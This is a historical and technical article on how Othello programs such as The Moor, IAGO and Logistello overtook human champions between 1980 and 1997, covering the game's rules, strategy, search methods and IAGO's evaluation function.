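# How Othello programs overtook the best human players, 1980 to 1997

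## Othello, and how a computer plays it

Othello is a two-player board game, and one of the earliest games of pure skill at which computer programs overtook the best human players. In June 1980 a program called The Moor won a tournament game against the reigning world champion, Hiroshi Inoue of Japan. In August 1997 another program, Logistello, won all six games it played against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami.

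The two results leave a wide range of possible dates for when programs passed the best human players. A weaker player sometimes beats a stronger one, so The Moor's win proves little by itself. The 6–0 score is strong evidence that programs were ahead by 1997, but they may have passed the best players years earlier.

Levy (1984), in *The intelligent gamer*, called The Moor's win the first by a program over a reigning world champion in a game of pure skill. His London company wrote The Moor, so he had an interest in the claim. He dated the game to June 1981, but Rosenbloom (1981), who had a program in the tournament, dates it to June 1980 in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*. Chess programs were far behind at the time. By Levy's account, none reached even the rating of an American master until September 1983.

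### The rules and where they come from

The board has 64 squares. The columns are lettered a to h from left to right, and the rows are numbered 1 to 8 from top to bottom, so a1 is the top left corner. Every disc is black on one side and white on the other. Play begins with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first.

To move, a player puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The line may run across, up and down or diagonally. The player then turns over every disc caught in this way. Here is a first move by Black, to f5 (B is black, W is white):

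```
     before             after Black plays f5

     c d e f g               c d e f g
  3  . . . . .            3  . . . . .
  4  . W B . .            4  . W B . .
  5  . B W . .            5  . B B B .
  6  . . . . .            6  . . . . .
```

The white disc on e5 is now between the new disc and the black disc on d5, so it turns black. White can answer at f6. The disc on e5 is then between f6 and the white disc on d4, along a diagonal, so it turns white again.

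A player must capture on every turn and passes only when no capture is possible. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require a player to turn over every disc caught by a move, even when it would be better to leave some alone. Discs never leave the board or change squares. The game ends when neither side can move, usually after 60 moves with the board full, and whoever has more discs wins.

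Othello has much the same rules as Reversi, an older English game. According to the British Othello Federation's *British Origins*, two Englishmen, Lewis Waterman and John W. Mollett, both claimed to have invented Reversi in 1883 and denounced each other as frauds. Unlike Othello, Reversi had no fixed starting position, and each player had a separate stock of 32 discs. In his article *Othello* (2000), Murakami, the champion who lost to Logistello, credits Goro Hasegawa with the modern name, design and rules. Othello went on sale in Japan in 1973 and sold an estimated million sets in its first month.

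The first world championship took place in Tokyo in October 1977. The World Othello Federation's *WOC history* lists only five players, each from a different country. The winner, Inoue, lost to The Moor less than three years later, which was the first time a program beat a world champion.

### Why the player with more discs is often losing

Capturing as many discs as possible throughout the game, as beginners usually do, is a poor strategy in Othello, even though the player with the most discs at the end wins. In January 1981, at a programs-only tournament called the Santa Cruz Open, The Moor played White against IAGO, which Paul Rosenbloom had written at Carnegie Mellon University. The Moor led by 32 discs to two after 30 moves, but IAGO won 51 to 13.

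Rosenbloom gives two reasons for the collapse. Nothing stopped Black from recapturing White's discs, and White had almost no choice of moves. Every move must capture at least one enemy disc, and only two black discs remained on the board, while Black had 32 white ones to aim at. IAGO could therefore leave The Moor only a few legal moves at each turn and, where possible, only bad ones. Rosenbloom doubted that The Moor was simply maximising its disc count, but he thought its play was greedy enough to show the danger of that strategy.

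The usual bad move is one that gives away a corner. A disc in a corner has no square beyond it on any line, so the opponent can never trap it. It is stable, meaning it will keep its colour until the end of the game. Once Black holds a1, a black disc on b1 is also safe, then one on c1, and so on along the edge. The square diagonally next to a corner (b2, g2, b7 or g7) is called an X-square. A disc there gives the opponent something to capture from the corner, and early in the game a move to an X-square nearly always loses that corner. Players who know this avoid X-squares until they run out of other moves and have to play there.

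Corners help a player win, but a player can give them up and still win. In the 51–13 game, IAGO moved to X-squares three times, at moves 29, 34 and 38, and gave up a corner each time. Murakami won the deciding game of his semi-final at the 1996 world championship 35–29 after giving up all four corners.

The Moor lacked mobility, the number of moves a player has available compared with the opponent. *Othello* (Rose, 2005), a manual by the 2001 world champion, shows how quickly a player can lose it. In one example, White has nine legal moves and picks the one that turns over the most discs, also nine. Seven of those discs lie next to empty squares, where Black can now play to turn them over, and Black's legal moves increase from seven to seventeen. After Black's reply, White has only two moves, both of which give up a corner.

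Discs beside empty squares matter even when no capture is available yet, because later moves may capture them. Potential mobility estimates a player's future moves from the opponent's discs that border empty squares. A long connected row of such discs is a wall, and its owner has nothing to capture on the far side.

Rose also used a program, WZebra, to test the effect of extra turns. He took a position from a common opening, just after White had moved, which WZebra scored at 1.73 discs in White's favour. When he gave White an extra turn, which would help in most games, the score changed to 8.84 discs against White. He kept skipping Black's turns until Black had only one disc on the board, and WZebra then scored the position at more than 34 discs against White.

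A player with fewer discs can still be behind. Rosenbloom reproduces a position in which Black has seven discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, each of which lets White take a corner. A low disc count tends to go with high mobility, but it is a poor substitute for measuring mobility directly.

Near the end, the main concern becomes who will make the last move, which players call parity. The opponent cannot recapture the discs that the last move turns over. There are 60 empty squares at the start, so White moves last if neither side ever passes. By the late game the empty squares have usually split into separate regions, and parity matters within each one. In a region of two squares, the player who moves there first lets the opponent take the last square.

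Rose illustrates this with a position from the 2001 world championship final. White had already lost a corner and had no safe move, but every region held an even number of empty squares except one, which held three. White played into that region, leaving only even regions, and then answered each of Black's moves in the same region. With best play by both sides, White wins 33 to 31. In such games, Black can try to force White to pass. If White cannot legally enter some region with an odd number of empty squares, Black leaves it alone and fills the rest of the board. White must then pass, which reverses the parity in Black's favour.

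### How a program looks ahead

A program chooses a move by trying out its legal moves in memory, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those. One move by one player is called a ply, so a six-ply search looks six moves ahead. The search usually cannot reach the end of the game, so the program needs an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without playing it out.

Suppose a crude formula adds ten points for each corner a player holds and one for each legal move the player has, then subtracts the same amounts for the opponent's corners and moves. If Black has one corner and four moves, and White has no corners and nine moves, Black's score is 10 + 4 − 9, or +5. If a corner were worth four points instead, the same position would score −1. Most of the knowledge in an Othello program is in the choice of what to count and how much weight to give it.

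The program then uses the scores at the end of the search to choose its move. Say Black can play A or B and White has two replies to each. After A the resulting positions score +3 and +5 for Black; after B they score −2 and +9. Black has to assume that White will make its best reply, the one with the lowest score for Black. That makes A worth +3 and B worth −2, so Black plays A.

In this example the program could have rejected B without looking at the +9. Once it had found that A was worth +3 and that one reply to B led to −2, B was worse than A whatever the other reply led to. Alpha-beta search applies this reasoning throughout, skipping moves once it has shown that they cannot change the choice. It gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth.

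Alpha-beta search greatly reduces the number of positions a program must examine. Othello has a branching factor of about ten, meaning that a search must consider about ten moves at each position on average. At ten moves per position, looking six plies ahead leads to a million positions (10⁶). Alpha-beta search reduces this to 1,999 if it always examines the best move first. Real programs do not order moves perfectly, so they save less. Rosenbloom measured a branching factor of 9.9 in IAGO's games and found that alpha-beta search reduced the effective figure to about 4. This let IAGO look 6.3 plies ahead on average, instead of four, for the same amount of work.

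The order in which a program searches moves matters a great deal, but before searching it has little information about which moves are good. The standard solution is to deepen the search one ply at a time. The program searches one ply ahead and ranks its moves, then searches two plies ahead starting with the best move so far, then three, and so on. If c4 leads after the three-ply search, the four-ply search begins with c4. With an effective branching factor of 4, each search takes about four times as long as the one before, so all the shallower searches together add only about a third to the time of the deepest. The method also suits play against the clock, because the program has a reasonable move ready whenever its time runs out.

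Even a deep search needs a good evaluation function. A six-ply search will miss the loss of a corner seven plies away unless the function measures some warning sign in the position, such as a shortage of moves.

Towards the end of the game, when few enough squares are empty, a program no longer needs the formula. It can follow every line to the finish and count the discs, which gives an exact result. This is called endgame solving. Murakami describes an endgame from the 1996 world championship, in which David Shaman, a former champion, had White against Karsten Feldborg with five squares left. Of White's four legal moves, one won, two drew and one lost. Shaman thought for several minutes, missed the win at g2 and drew 32–32. Murakami adds that most experienced players, himself included, would have made the same mistake.

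A computer can easily solve the last few moves of a game. Players can fill the last five squares in at most 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. The maximum rises to about 3.6 million orders for ten squares and 1.3 trillion for fifteen, though the rules forbid many of them and alpha-beta search skips many more. A program can start solving earlier in the game if it only checks whether a move wins, draws or loses, because it can stop at the first winning line without finding the largest margin.

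### Programs and events, 1977 to 1997

- October 1977: BYTE magazine prints a short program in the BASIC language by Richard Duda. In the sample game that Duda (1977), in *Othello, a New Ancient Game*, supplies with it, a human beats the program 44 to 20.
- June 1980: The Moor wins its game against Inoue.
- January 1981: IAGO wins all eight of its games at Santa Cruz.
- 1983: Jonathan Cerf, the 1980 world champion, beats the program ODIN in two straight games, capturing every disc in both. In the World Othello Federation's *Interview with Jonathan Cerf* (2025) he has forgotten that match but remembers losing a public game to a program.
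- Second half of the 1980s: Kai-Fu Lee, whose work appears in the Chess Programming Wiki's bibliography of Othello programs, develops BILL with Sanjoy Mahajan at Carnegie Mellon.
- 1993: Michael Buro develops Logistello.
- 4–7 August 1997: Logistello beats Murakami 6–0 in Princeton, New Jersey.

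## The case that programs matched the champions by 1981

The beginning of 1981 is the earliest date anyone seriously proposes for programs matching the best human players. That spring Jonathan Cerf, who had won the world title the previous October, wrote in *Othello Quarterly* that the top programs were "now equal (if not superior) to the best human players". Rosenbloom quotes him on the opening page of *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* and makes the same claim for his own program, IAGO. Levy made a weaker claim in 1984, saying that programs had been beating the strongest people "from time to time".

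The case for 1981 starts in June 1980, when the reigning world champion and his eventual successor each lost a game to a program. Programs then improved quickly. By January 1981 IAGO was beating all the others, including new versions of programs that had finished close to the two champions. The new world champion saw this progress and conceded that programs had caught up. Rosenbloom later used IAGO to analyze the two games that had decided the 1980 title, and it found serious mistakes by the loser.

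### Northwestern, June 1980

Peter Frey of Northwestern University organised a tournament there for two people and six programs, all invited. The people were Hiroshi Inoue, the world champion, and Cerf, the United States champion. They had met in the last world final, which Inoue won 41–23 and 50–14, according to the World Othello Federation's *World Othello Championship 1979*. The programs included The Moor and an early version of IAGO, as well as one by Frey and one by Dan and Kathe Spracklen.

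IAGO finished fifth. It lost to both people, and against the other five programs it won three games, lost one and drew one. It played seven games, enough to meet every other entrant once, so the tournament was probably a round robin. Frey, in a report for Byte (1981), ranks IAGO third among the programs, behind the Spracklens' and his own. The two people, Inoue and Cerf, must therefore have taken the other two places in the top four. The Moor, the program that beat Inoue, must have finished sixth or lower.

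Rosenbloom thought it noteworthy that both people had lost to a program at Northwestern, though he does not say which program beat Cerf. Those losses are quite compatible with the people being much stronger than the programs. If a champion wins nine games out of ten against any of these programs, the chance of winning six in a row is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the champion would still lose at least one game in nearly half of all such tournaments. Two champions of that strength would both lose a game about 22% of the time. If they won only eight games in ten, they would both lose a game about 54% of the time.

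Inoue's 43–21 win over IAGO suggests that he was the stronger player. Near the end he made six moves in a row because IAGO had no legal move between them. The early IAGO mostly scored discs by the squares they occupied, and Inoue had taken away its mobility. In response, Rosenbloom gave mobility a large role in the next version.

The Moor's win almost certainly took place in 1980, although Levy dates it to 19 June 1981. Inoue was no longer champion by then, because Cerf had taken the title in London in October 1980, according to the World Othello Federation's *World Othello Championship 1980*. Frey also puts the tournament six months before the one at Santa Cruz in January 1981. Levy probably got only the year wrong.

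Some histories also describe a six-game match in which The Moor won one game against Inoue, but Levy, who had every reason to mention a match, describes a single tournament game. The figure of six may come from the six programs that Inoue faced. In an online discussion after Logistello beat Murakami, Ingo Althoefer called their contest "the first such match" between a program and the human world champion (Luebke and Althoefer, 1997).

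The authorship of The Moor is less certain. Rosenbloom credits Levy and Kevin O'Connell, who entered the Santa Cruz tournament together for a London firm, Philidor Software. Other accounts credit Levy and Mike Reeve. Levy wrote only that the program came from his company, so Reeve may have done some or all of the programming there.

### Santa Cruz, January 1981

Frey's second tournament took place at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on 17 and 18 January 1981. It was open to any program, and twenty entered. No people competed. Each program had 30 minutes for all its moves in a game. After each round, Frey's pairing software matched programs with similar records, so programs that kept winning faced stronger opponents.

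| Place | Program | Authors | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IAGO | Paul Rosenbloom | 8–0 |
| 2 | Aldaron | Charles Heath | 7–1 |
| 3 | Reversi Challenger | Dan and Kathe Spracklen | 7–3 |
| 4= | Frey's entry | Peter Frey | 7–4 |
| 4= | Atkin and Frey's entry | Larry Atkin, Peter Frey | 5–4 |
| 12 | The Moor | David Levy, Kevin O'Connell | 4–4 |

Some programs played more than eight games because Cerf, who directed the tournament, arranged playoffs to separate those with equal records.

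IAGO beat the four programs ranked just below it. It also won two unofficial games, and over the ten games it averaged 44 discs to its opponents' 20. In June it had finished behind the Spracklens' program, but now it beat their new one, Reversi Challenger, 60–3, although their unofficial game was much closer, at 37–27.

The rest of the field had improved as well. Frey wrote in Byte that any of the top eight programs at Santa Cruz could probably have beaten the best program from Northwestern. This is the strongest part of the argument for 1981, because the Spracklens' and Frey's programs had shared the top four places at Northwestern with Inoue and Cerf in June. If even the eighth-best program was now stronger than those two, and IAGO was beating every opponent, then IAGO should have been a match for the champions.

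However, strength against programs may not carry over to people. Programs that measure similar things have similar weaknesses, and they won't exploit the ones they share. Rosenbloom noticed that Aldaron, the runner-up, seemed to use much the same information as IAGO. A strong human player might have approached the game quite differently, as Inoue had done in June.

IAGO's perfect record also owed something to luck. In its game against Aldaron, IAGO had eleven legal moves with 19 squares left, which looks like excellent mobility, but seven of those moves immediately gave away a corner. IAGO's evaluation function counted all eleven equally, and the program kept rating its position favourable until its search reached the coming loss. Aldaron then had a certain 34–30 win, but with two squares left it played the wrong one and lost 34–30.

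It was the only game Aldaron lost, and Rosenbloom admitted in a footnote that IAGO had in some sense won the tournament "by a fluke". IAGO won their unofficial rematch 40–24. But in the official game, the eventual winner badly misjudged the middle game, and the second-best program went wrong two moves from the end, when a computer has almost nothing left to calculate.

### Cerf's verdict, and his refusal to play

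Cerf knew the programs well when he called them equal or superior. He had played against them at Northwestern, had just watched the best of them for a weekend, and had been practising against several. According to Frey, Cerf said the practice had noticeably improved his endgame. Frey suggested in Byte that this might be the first time a program had played a complex strategy game well enough to be a useful practice partner for the world champion.

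A world champion also has little to gain by announcing that machines have caught up with him. Fidelity Electronics, the Spracklens' company, had helped pay for Cerf's flight. This slight connection seems unlikely to have mattered much, because the program he had most reason to praise belonged to Rosenbloom.

How well Cerf could judge "the best human players" is less clear. In his 2025 interview with the World Othello Federation, he said he had believed in 1979 that the best 500 players in the world were all Japanese. He thought he reached the final that year because each country could send only one player. He never felt that he was a great player, and he retired in 1981 because he did not expect to keep his title.

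These recollections are modest and come more than forty years later, but the 1980 results give them some support. On the first day of the London championship, Cerf lost 43–21 to Takuya Mimura, the Japanese champion. He then beat Mimura 44–20 and 43–21 in the final, though Cerf said Mimura had been winning the first of those games midway through. Before those losses, no Japanese player had lost a game in international competition. Cerf's rating was the highest in the United States, but it made him a "high expert" on a scale that went up to senior master. A program could have been as good as Cerf in 1981 and still been weaker than a number of players in Japan.

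A match would have helped, and Rosenbloom tried to arrange one between IAGO and Cerf. Cerf declined in print, writing that his schedule was very full and that he would "see to it that it remains that way for the foreseeable future".

Cerf may have refused because he expected to lose. But he said in 2025 that he had immediately regretted agreeing to the public game he lost to a program, perhaps the one at Northwestern, because he felt he was letting other human players down. Someone who feels that way might refuse even a match he had a good chance of winning, so the refusal is consistent with the verdict he had published but adds little evidence for it.

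### IAGO and the 1980 title games

Since Cerf would not play, Rosenbloom compared IAGO with the experts indirectly, using the two games of the 1980 final. At each position he had IAGO choose a move in the time it would have had in a tournament, then evaluate the move Cerf or Mimura had made. If IAGO chose the same moves as the finalists, or better ones, that would suggest it could play at their level.

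In the comparison, IAGO relied on its evaluation function for moves 1 to 45, which could be wrong. From move 46 on, it solved the endgame exactly.

| Game | Player | Final discs | Moves matched, 1–45 | Moves matched, 46–60 | Average discs lost per move, 46–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cerf | 44 | 52% | 88% | 0.7 |
| 1 | Mimura | 20 | 55% | 86% | 4.0 |
| 2 | Mimura | 21 | 43% | 86% | 1.4 |
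| 2 | Cerf | 43 | 50% | 88% | 0.5 |
| Both | Both | – | 50% | 87% | 1.6 |

IAGO agreed with the experts on half of the first 45 moves. A typical position has about ten legal moves, so this is far more agreement than chance would produce. It is also higher than the 38% of expert moves that Arthur Samuel's program had earlier matched in checkers.

But it is not clear what percentage a world-class player should get, because Rosenbloom had no figure for how often two human experts choose the same move. He also saw that the measure could mislead, since a low match could mean either that IAGO was better than the finalists or that it was worse. The percentages cannot distinguish between the two cases because they only measure how often the experts' moves matched IAGO's own choices.

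Agreement with IAGO also didn't correspond to winning. Over the whole first game, both players matched its choices 62% of the time, yet Cerf won by 24 discs. IAGO's scores were slightly more informative. The average gap between the scores of IAGO's choice and the move played was smaller for Cerf, who won both games, than for Mimura.

Even that comparison leaves out two of Cerf's moves, 39 and 41 of the first game, which Rosenbloom removed because IAGO had badly misjudged them. Move 39, for instance, let White take the corner at h1. IAGO scored each edge of the board separately, so it rated White's right-hand edge as good, with a corner available. It did not account for the fact that taking the corner would wreck White's position along the top. Removing the two moves was reasonable, since they would have swamped the averages. But they are among the few in the first 45 where it is clear whether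 Cerf or IAGO was right, and Cerf was right about both.

The last fifteen moves are better evidence because IAGO's answers there do not depend on anyone's judgement. The percentages correspond to one imperfect move by each player in each game. The worst was Mimura's 46th move in the first game, b2. Playing g7 would have limited his loss to two discs at most, but he lost by 24.

So IAGO was more accurate than either finalist over the last fifteen moves, which is the strongest evidence that programs had matched the champions by 1981. But it does not show that IAGO would have beaten them. None of the four late errors changed the winner of a game. Mimura was already losing by move 46 both times, and perfect play from there would only have reduced the margin. It would not have saved a program in the same position either.

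Rosenbloom ran another test to see where Mimura had gone wrong in the second game. He took the position after move 38 and had IAGO play both sides, with two minutes for each move. Mimura's side won 34–30, where Mimura himself had lost 43–21. His position was apparently still playable at that point, and he spoiled it in the next few moves. But some of the improvement may have come from IAGO playing Cerf's side less well than Cerf did, and the test does not show how much.

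### The missing games against people

The case for 1981 depends on games between the improved programs and strong human players, and there are very few. Programs did not play in human tournaments at the time. IAGO routinely beat everyone who played it in Carnegie Mellon's computer science department, including Rosenbloom, who did not consider himself a serious player. When Rosenbloom wrote his report, the version of IAGO that won at Santa Cruz had never played a top human player in competition.

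Levy writes that The Moor, after beating Inoue, defeated the 1981 British champion 61–2. He gives the champion's name as Neil Cosel, probably a misspelling of Neil Cogle, the English player at the 1980 world championship. If so, the score is impressive, because Cogle had lost to Cerf in London by only 33–31. But this is again a single game, and it doesn't prove that The Moor, which came twelfth out of twenty at Santa Cruz, had reached championship level.

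Cerf's two wipe-outs of ODIN in 1983, the best-known later result, count against this case. Frey and Larry Atkin wrote ODIN, and their two entries had shared fourth place at Santa Cruz. IAGO had beaten both of those entries, so ODIN's defeat does not show that IAGO would have lost too. But a stronger player rarely wins by a wipe-out, let alone twice in a row. Cerf may have found a particular weakness in ODIN and steered both games towards it, which the programs at Santa Cruz had never done to one another.

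## How IAGO chose its moves

Most of the people who wrote the leading Othello programs of 1981 kept their methods secret, many because they were selling the program. Rosenbloom published his in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*, so IAGO is the best guide to what a top program of the time could and could not evaluate. He knew very little about Othello or game-playing programs when he started, and estimated the total effort at about five months of work for one person.

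### Weighted squares and the loss to Inoue

The version that played at Northwestern in June 1980 gave every square a value. To score a position, it added up the values of the squares its own discs occupied and subtracted the values of the opponent's. Norvig (1991), in *othello.lisp*, a file of code from his textbook on AI programming, uses a typical set of values. These are the ones for the top left quarter of the board, which the other three quarters mirror:

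```
       a     b     c     d
  1   120   -20    20     5
  2   -20   -40    -5    -5
  3    20    -5    15     3
  4     5    -5     3     3
```

A program with these values takes corners and avoids the squares beside them, so it plays much better than one that counts discs. But the values describe only the discs on the board, not where either player can move next, so a program can have a good score even when it is about to run out of moves.

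Inoue beat IAGO by restricting its moves for most of the second half of the game. Near the end, he played c8, h8, g7, a7, a1 and a2 in succession, and IAGO had to pass each time. Norvig's values penalise three of those squares (g7, a7 and a2), but Inoue risked nothing by playing there because IAGO could not reply. The six moves also gave him many stable discs.

### The 1981 formula

For the next version, Rosenbloom wrote an evaluation function with four parts. In the formula below, m is the number of the move, from 1 to 60:

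```
  score =   (312 + 6.24m) × edge stability
          +            36 × internal stability
          +             C × current mobility
          +            99 × potential mobility

  C = 50 + 2m  up to move 25
  C = 75 + m   from move 25 on
```

Each part runs from −1,000 to 1,000, and positive numbers favour the player IAGO is scoring the position for. Edge stability measures how many discs a player has secured, or is likely to secure, along the sides of the board. Internal stability does the same for the interior squares. Current mobility covers only the moves available now.

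Two of the weights grow during the game. The edge weight rises from 318 at the first move to 686 at the last, and the weight on current mobility from 52 to 135. Rosenbloom deliberately weighted the edges about five times as heavily as current mobility throughout. In the middle game the two sides' edge scores are usually close, so mobility decides most moves. Once IAGO can win a substantial part of an edge, the edge term outweighs the others and the program starts collecting stable discs, without a separate rule for when the middle game is over.

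Internal stability has the smallest weight and proved of little use. IAGO starts from the occupied corners and works inwards. It marks a disc as stable if, along each of the four lines through it, the disc touches either the edge of the board or a stable disc of its own colour. This test never marks an unstable disc as stable, but it misses many stable ones. In one position from the game against Reversi Challenger, it found only four of the twelve stable discs. In close games, players rarely have internal stable discs until the board is nearly full, and by then IAGO could solve the rest of the game exactly.

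### A table of 6,561 edges

IAGO scored each side of the board by looking it up in a table. A side has eight squares, including both corners, and each square is black, white or empty, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements. A separate program worked out a value for each one in advance.

The edge values are for Black, assuming Black moves next. An entire edge can depend on whose turn it is. When Inoue played c8 and then h8, he secured seven squares along the bottom. If it had been Black's turn, IAGO could have played c8 and secured seven squares there itself. To score an edge with White to move, IAGO swaps the colours, looks up the new edge and reverses the sign.

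The calculation of the table began with a fixed number of points for each disc, depending on its square and on how safe it was:

| Square | Stable | Safe for one move | Open to capture next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (a1) | 700 | – | – |
| Next to the corner (b1) | 1,200 | 200 | −25 |
| Third (c1) | 1,000 | 200 | 75 |
| Fourth (d1) | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

Suppose Black has a disc on b1, White has one on c1 and the rest of the edge is empty. White can capture b1 by playing a1, and Black can capture c1 by playing d1. Black scores −25 for its own disc and loses 75 for White's, for a total of −100. If Black also holds a1, the disc on b1 is stable, and Black scores 700 for the corner and 1,200 for b1, minus 75 for White's disc, for a total of 1,825. The corner belongs to two edges, so its 700 points count in both.

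These starting values ignore the players' later moves, so the program improved them by working backwards from full edges. Nobody can play on a full edge, and all its discs are stable, so its value is final. For an edge with one empty square, the program looks up the edge's value after Black fills that square and multiplies it by the probability that Black will be able to play there. The new value is the better of this result and the value of leaving the edge as it is, which Black can always do. The program continues with two empty squares, then three, until it reaches the empty edge. Rosenbloom used the table produced by five complete passes.

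The probabilities are necessary because the table covers only one edge of the board. If Black can capture discs along that edge, the move is legal and its probability is 1. Otherwise the move is legal only if it captures discs towards the middle, which the table doesn't cover. Rosenbloom set the probability of such a move to zero for a corner and estimated it for the other six squares from the discs on either side.

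Norvig (1991) wrote an approximation of IAGO, in *othello2.lisp*, using his own estimates of the probability that a player can move to a given edge square. The probability is 0.1 if both neighbouring squares are empty and up to 0.7 if both hold enemy discs. Suppose Black has a 0.7 chance of being able to make a move that leads to an edge worth 1,000 points, and leaving the edge alone is worth 200. Under Rosenbloom's rule, the edge is worth 700, the larger of 0.7 × 1,000 and 200. Norvig's code also includes the 30% chance that the move is unavailable and Black has to settle for 200, so the edge is worth 700 + 0.3 × 200 = 760.

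### Correcting for X-squares

A table of edges doesn't include the X-squares, so Rosenbloom added a correction for them. Norvig later solved the problem by adding the two nearest X-squares to each edge, which makes ten squares and 59,049 entries.

Strong players sometimes have good reasons to play on an X-square while the corner is empty, so he did not forbid IAGO from doing it. In the first game of the 1980 final, Cerf played on the X-square g2 at move 45. Mimura took the corner at h1, which helped him down the right side, but Cerf then secured discs along the other three sides. Even when an X-square move gains nothing else, it can give a player who is running out of safe moves one more.

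IAGO therefore estimated what each X-square disc was likely to cost. It imagined the opponent's disc in the corner, turned over the discs this would capture along the two edges and looked up the new edges in the table. If the result was worse than the present position, it mixed the two values according to the probability p that the opponent would really get the corner:

```
  expected value = p × (value after losing the corner)
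                   + (1 − p) × (present value)
```

Rosenbloom set p, the probability that the opponent would take the corner, to 1 − m/120, where m is the move number. He made p fall over the game because an opponent has fewer ways to exploit the X-square as the board fills up. If the corner was already occupied, p was zero. At move 30, p is 0.75. If the corner and its edges are worth 200 points now and would be worth −600 after the opponent took the corner, their expected value is 0.75 × (−600) + 0.25 × 200 = −400.

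He also meant to set p to 1 when the opponent could take the corner immediately by way of the X-square. By an oversight, the program never checked for this, so at move 30 it would have treated an immediate threat to the corner as only 75% certain. The correction still worked well, allowing IAGO to give up three corners to The Moor at Santa Cruz and win 51–13.

### Counting moves

Current mobility comes from a single formula. If p is the player's count of moves and o is the opponent's, the score is

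```
  1000 × (p − o) / (p + o + 2)
```

with any fraction dropped. Subtracting one count from the other would be simpler, but it would give the wrong order of importance. A player with 15 moves against 11 is four ahead, while a player with four against one is only three ahead. Yet the first opponent still has plenty of choice, and the second has to play the one move available, however bad it is. The formula gives 1000 × 4/28, or 142, for 15 against 11, and 1000 × 3/7, or 428, for four against one. The smaller lead is worth three times as much.

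IAGO's counts also allow for squares that both players could use. Rosenbloom assumed that each player had an even chance of getting such a square, so a shared square counts one and a square open to only one player counts two. If Black has three possible moves, White has two and they share one, Black's count is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and White's is 2 + 1 = 3. Black's score is then 1000 × 2/10 = 200. If Black has four moves, White has one and they share none, the counts are 8 and 2 and Black's score is 500.

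At move 30, current mobility has a weight of 75 + 30 = 105, so this lead of four moves to one adds 105 × 500 = 52,500 to the evaluation. The weight on the edges at that point is 312 + 6.24 × 30 = 499.2. Suppose the same player has a small disadvantage on the edges, −50, a potential mobility of 200 and no advantage in internal stability:

| Part | Score | Weight at move 30 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
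| Edge stability | −50 | 499.2 | −24,960 |
| Internal stability | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Current mobility | 500 | 105 | 52,500 |
| Potential mobility | 200 | 99 | 19,800 |
| Total | | | 47,340 |

The player is well ahead, but if a move worsened the edge score from −50 to −200, the edges would contribute −99,840 and the total would drop to −27,540. IAGO would choose such a move only if it gained a great deal elsewhere.

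IAGO measured potential mobility with three counts: the opponent's discs next to an empty square, the empty squares next to an opponent's disc, and the pairs made up of an opponent's disc and an empty square next to it. An empty square next to three of the opponent's discs added one to the second count and three to the third, because a player has more chances to capture from there. IAGO put each count through the formula it used for current mobility and added the results.

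None of these counts depends on whether the player has a disc at the far end of the line, which a capture requires. IAGO often had one anyway, because its greedy edge table led it to keep placing discs on the edges of the board. Rosenbloom tried a less greedy table, which improved IAGO's edge play. But with fewer discs on the edges, IAGO could not turn its potential moves into real ones, and the change caused more problems than it solved.

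### How the parts worked together

In its 60–3 loss to IAGO, Reversi Challenger played Black and built a wall of discs along the top of its position. Black could not move anywhere in the upper half of the board until IAGO broke through, while IAGO had several possible moves across the wall. This potential mobility became an actual lead in legal moves. After move 32, every move Black had gave up a corner. IAGO's edge score, which had hardly changed for 30 moves, then rose sharply.

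Rosenbloom found a similar order of events when he ran IAGO on the second game of the 1980 final. A lead in legal moves always followed a peak in potential mobility, so potential mobility did seem to give advance warning of a lead. The edge scores again stayed almost level for most of the game, then rose sharply in Cerf's favour after Mimura's mistakes.

Although the edges had by far the largest weight, mobility usually determined who won them. A contributor to a 1986 Usenet discussion, *Othello Game in C with Lookahead*, similarly argued that a good edge table helps a program avoid losing, but mobility makes it strong.

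### Finding the best order of moves

IAGO applied this formula to about 10,000 positions per move. It searched to an average depth of 6.3 plies, meaning it usually finished a six-ply search and had looked at about three-tenths of its possible moves at seven plies when it stopped.

Counting legal moves took most of the time IAGO spent evaluating a position. The count took 3.4 milliseconds for each player and the rest of the formula took half a millisecond, so a full evaluation needed 7.3 milliseconds. Rosenbloom reduced this in two ways. IAGO counted one player's moves a ply earlier and reused the number for all the positions that followed, about four on average. It also counted legal moves last and stopped once no possible total could affect the choice. Together these changes cut the average to 3.95 milliseconds.

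The other large saving came from the order in which IAGO searched moves. IAGO kept the first three plies of its search in memory and sorted them by the scores from the previous, shallower search. Deeper in the search, it used what programmers call a killer table, which listed and rated all the possible replies to every move by either player. A reply gained a few points whenever it was legal and many more whenever it proved best or allowed the search to skip the remaining moves. If a1 had repeatedly been the best reply to b2, IAGO would try a1 first the next time b2 came up, even in a different position.

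To find out how much these methods helped, Rosenbloom tested twelve combinations on the same six positions, which he drew at random from five games of the 1980 world championship. Two came from the first 15 moves, two from the next 15 and two from moves 31 to 45. IAGO saved none, one or three plies of the search, and ordered the remaining moves in one of four ways. It went across the board from left to right and top to bottom, started with the most valuable squares, used a simpler killer table based on the move number, or used the table of replies. The results are average branching factors, so lower is better:

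| Plies saved | Across the board | Valuable squares first | Killers by move number | Killers by reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

With perfect ordering, the branching factor for these positions would have been 3.9. IAGO's standard method, in the bottom right corner of the table, came close at 4.1, while the worst method had 5.6. The difference multiplies at every ply, so searching six plies leads to about 31,000 positions at 5.6 and about 4,750 at 4.1. For the same amount of work, IAGO could therefore look roughly one ply further ahead than with the worst method.

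The killer tables made the most difference. Both were clearly better than the two fixed orders, but the small gap between the two tables could be due to chance. Saving three plies was clearly better than saving one. It helped a great deal when the rest of the ordering was poor, but with the table of replies it reduced the figure only from 4.2 to 4.1, so the benefits of the two methods partly overlapped. Six positions are too few to settle the finer comparisons.

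### Dividing the clock

Rosenbloom held back two and a half of IAGO's 30 minutes for each game in case the computer had problems. At each turn, the program multiplied its remaining time by a fraction that depended on the move number, then subtracted ten seconds for tasks other than choosing a move. It spent very little time on the first move as Black, because the four possibilities are mirror images of one another.

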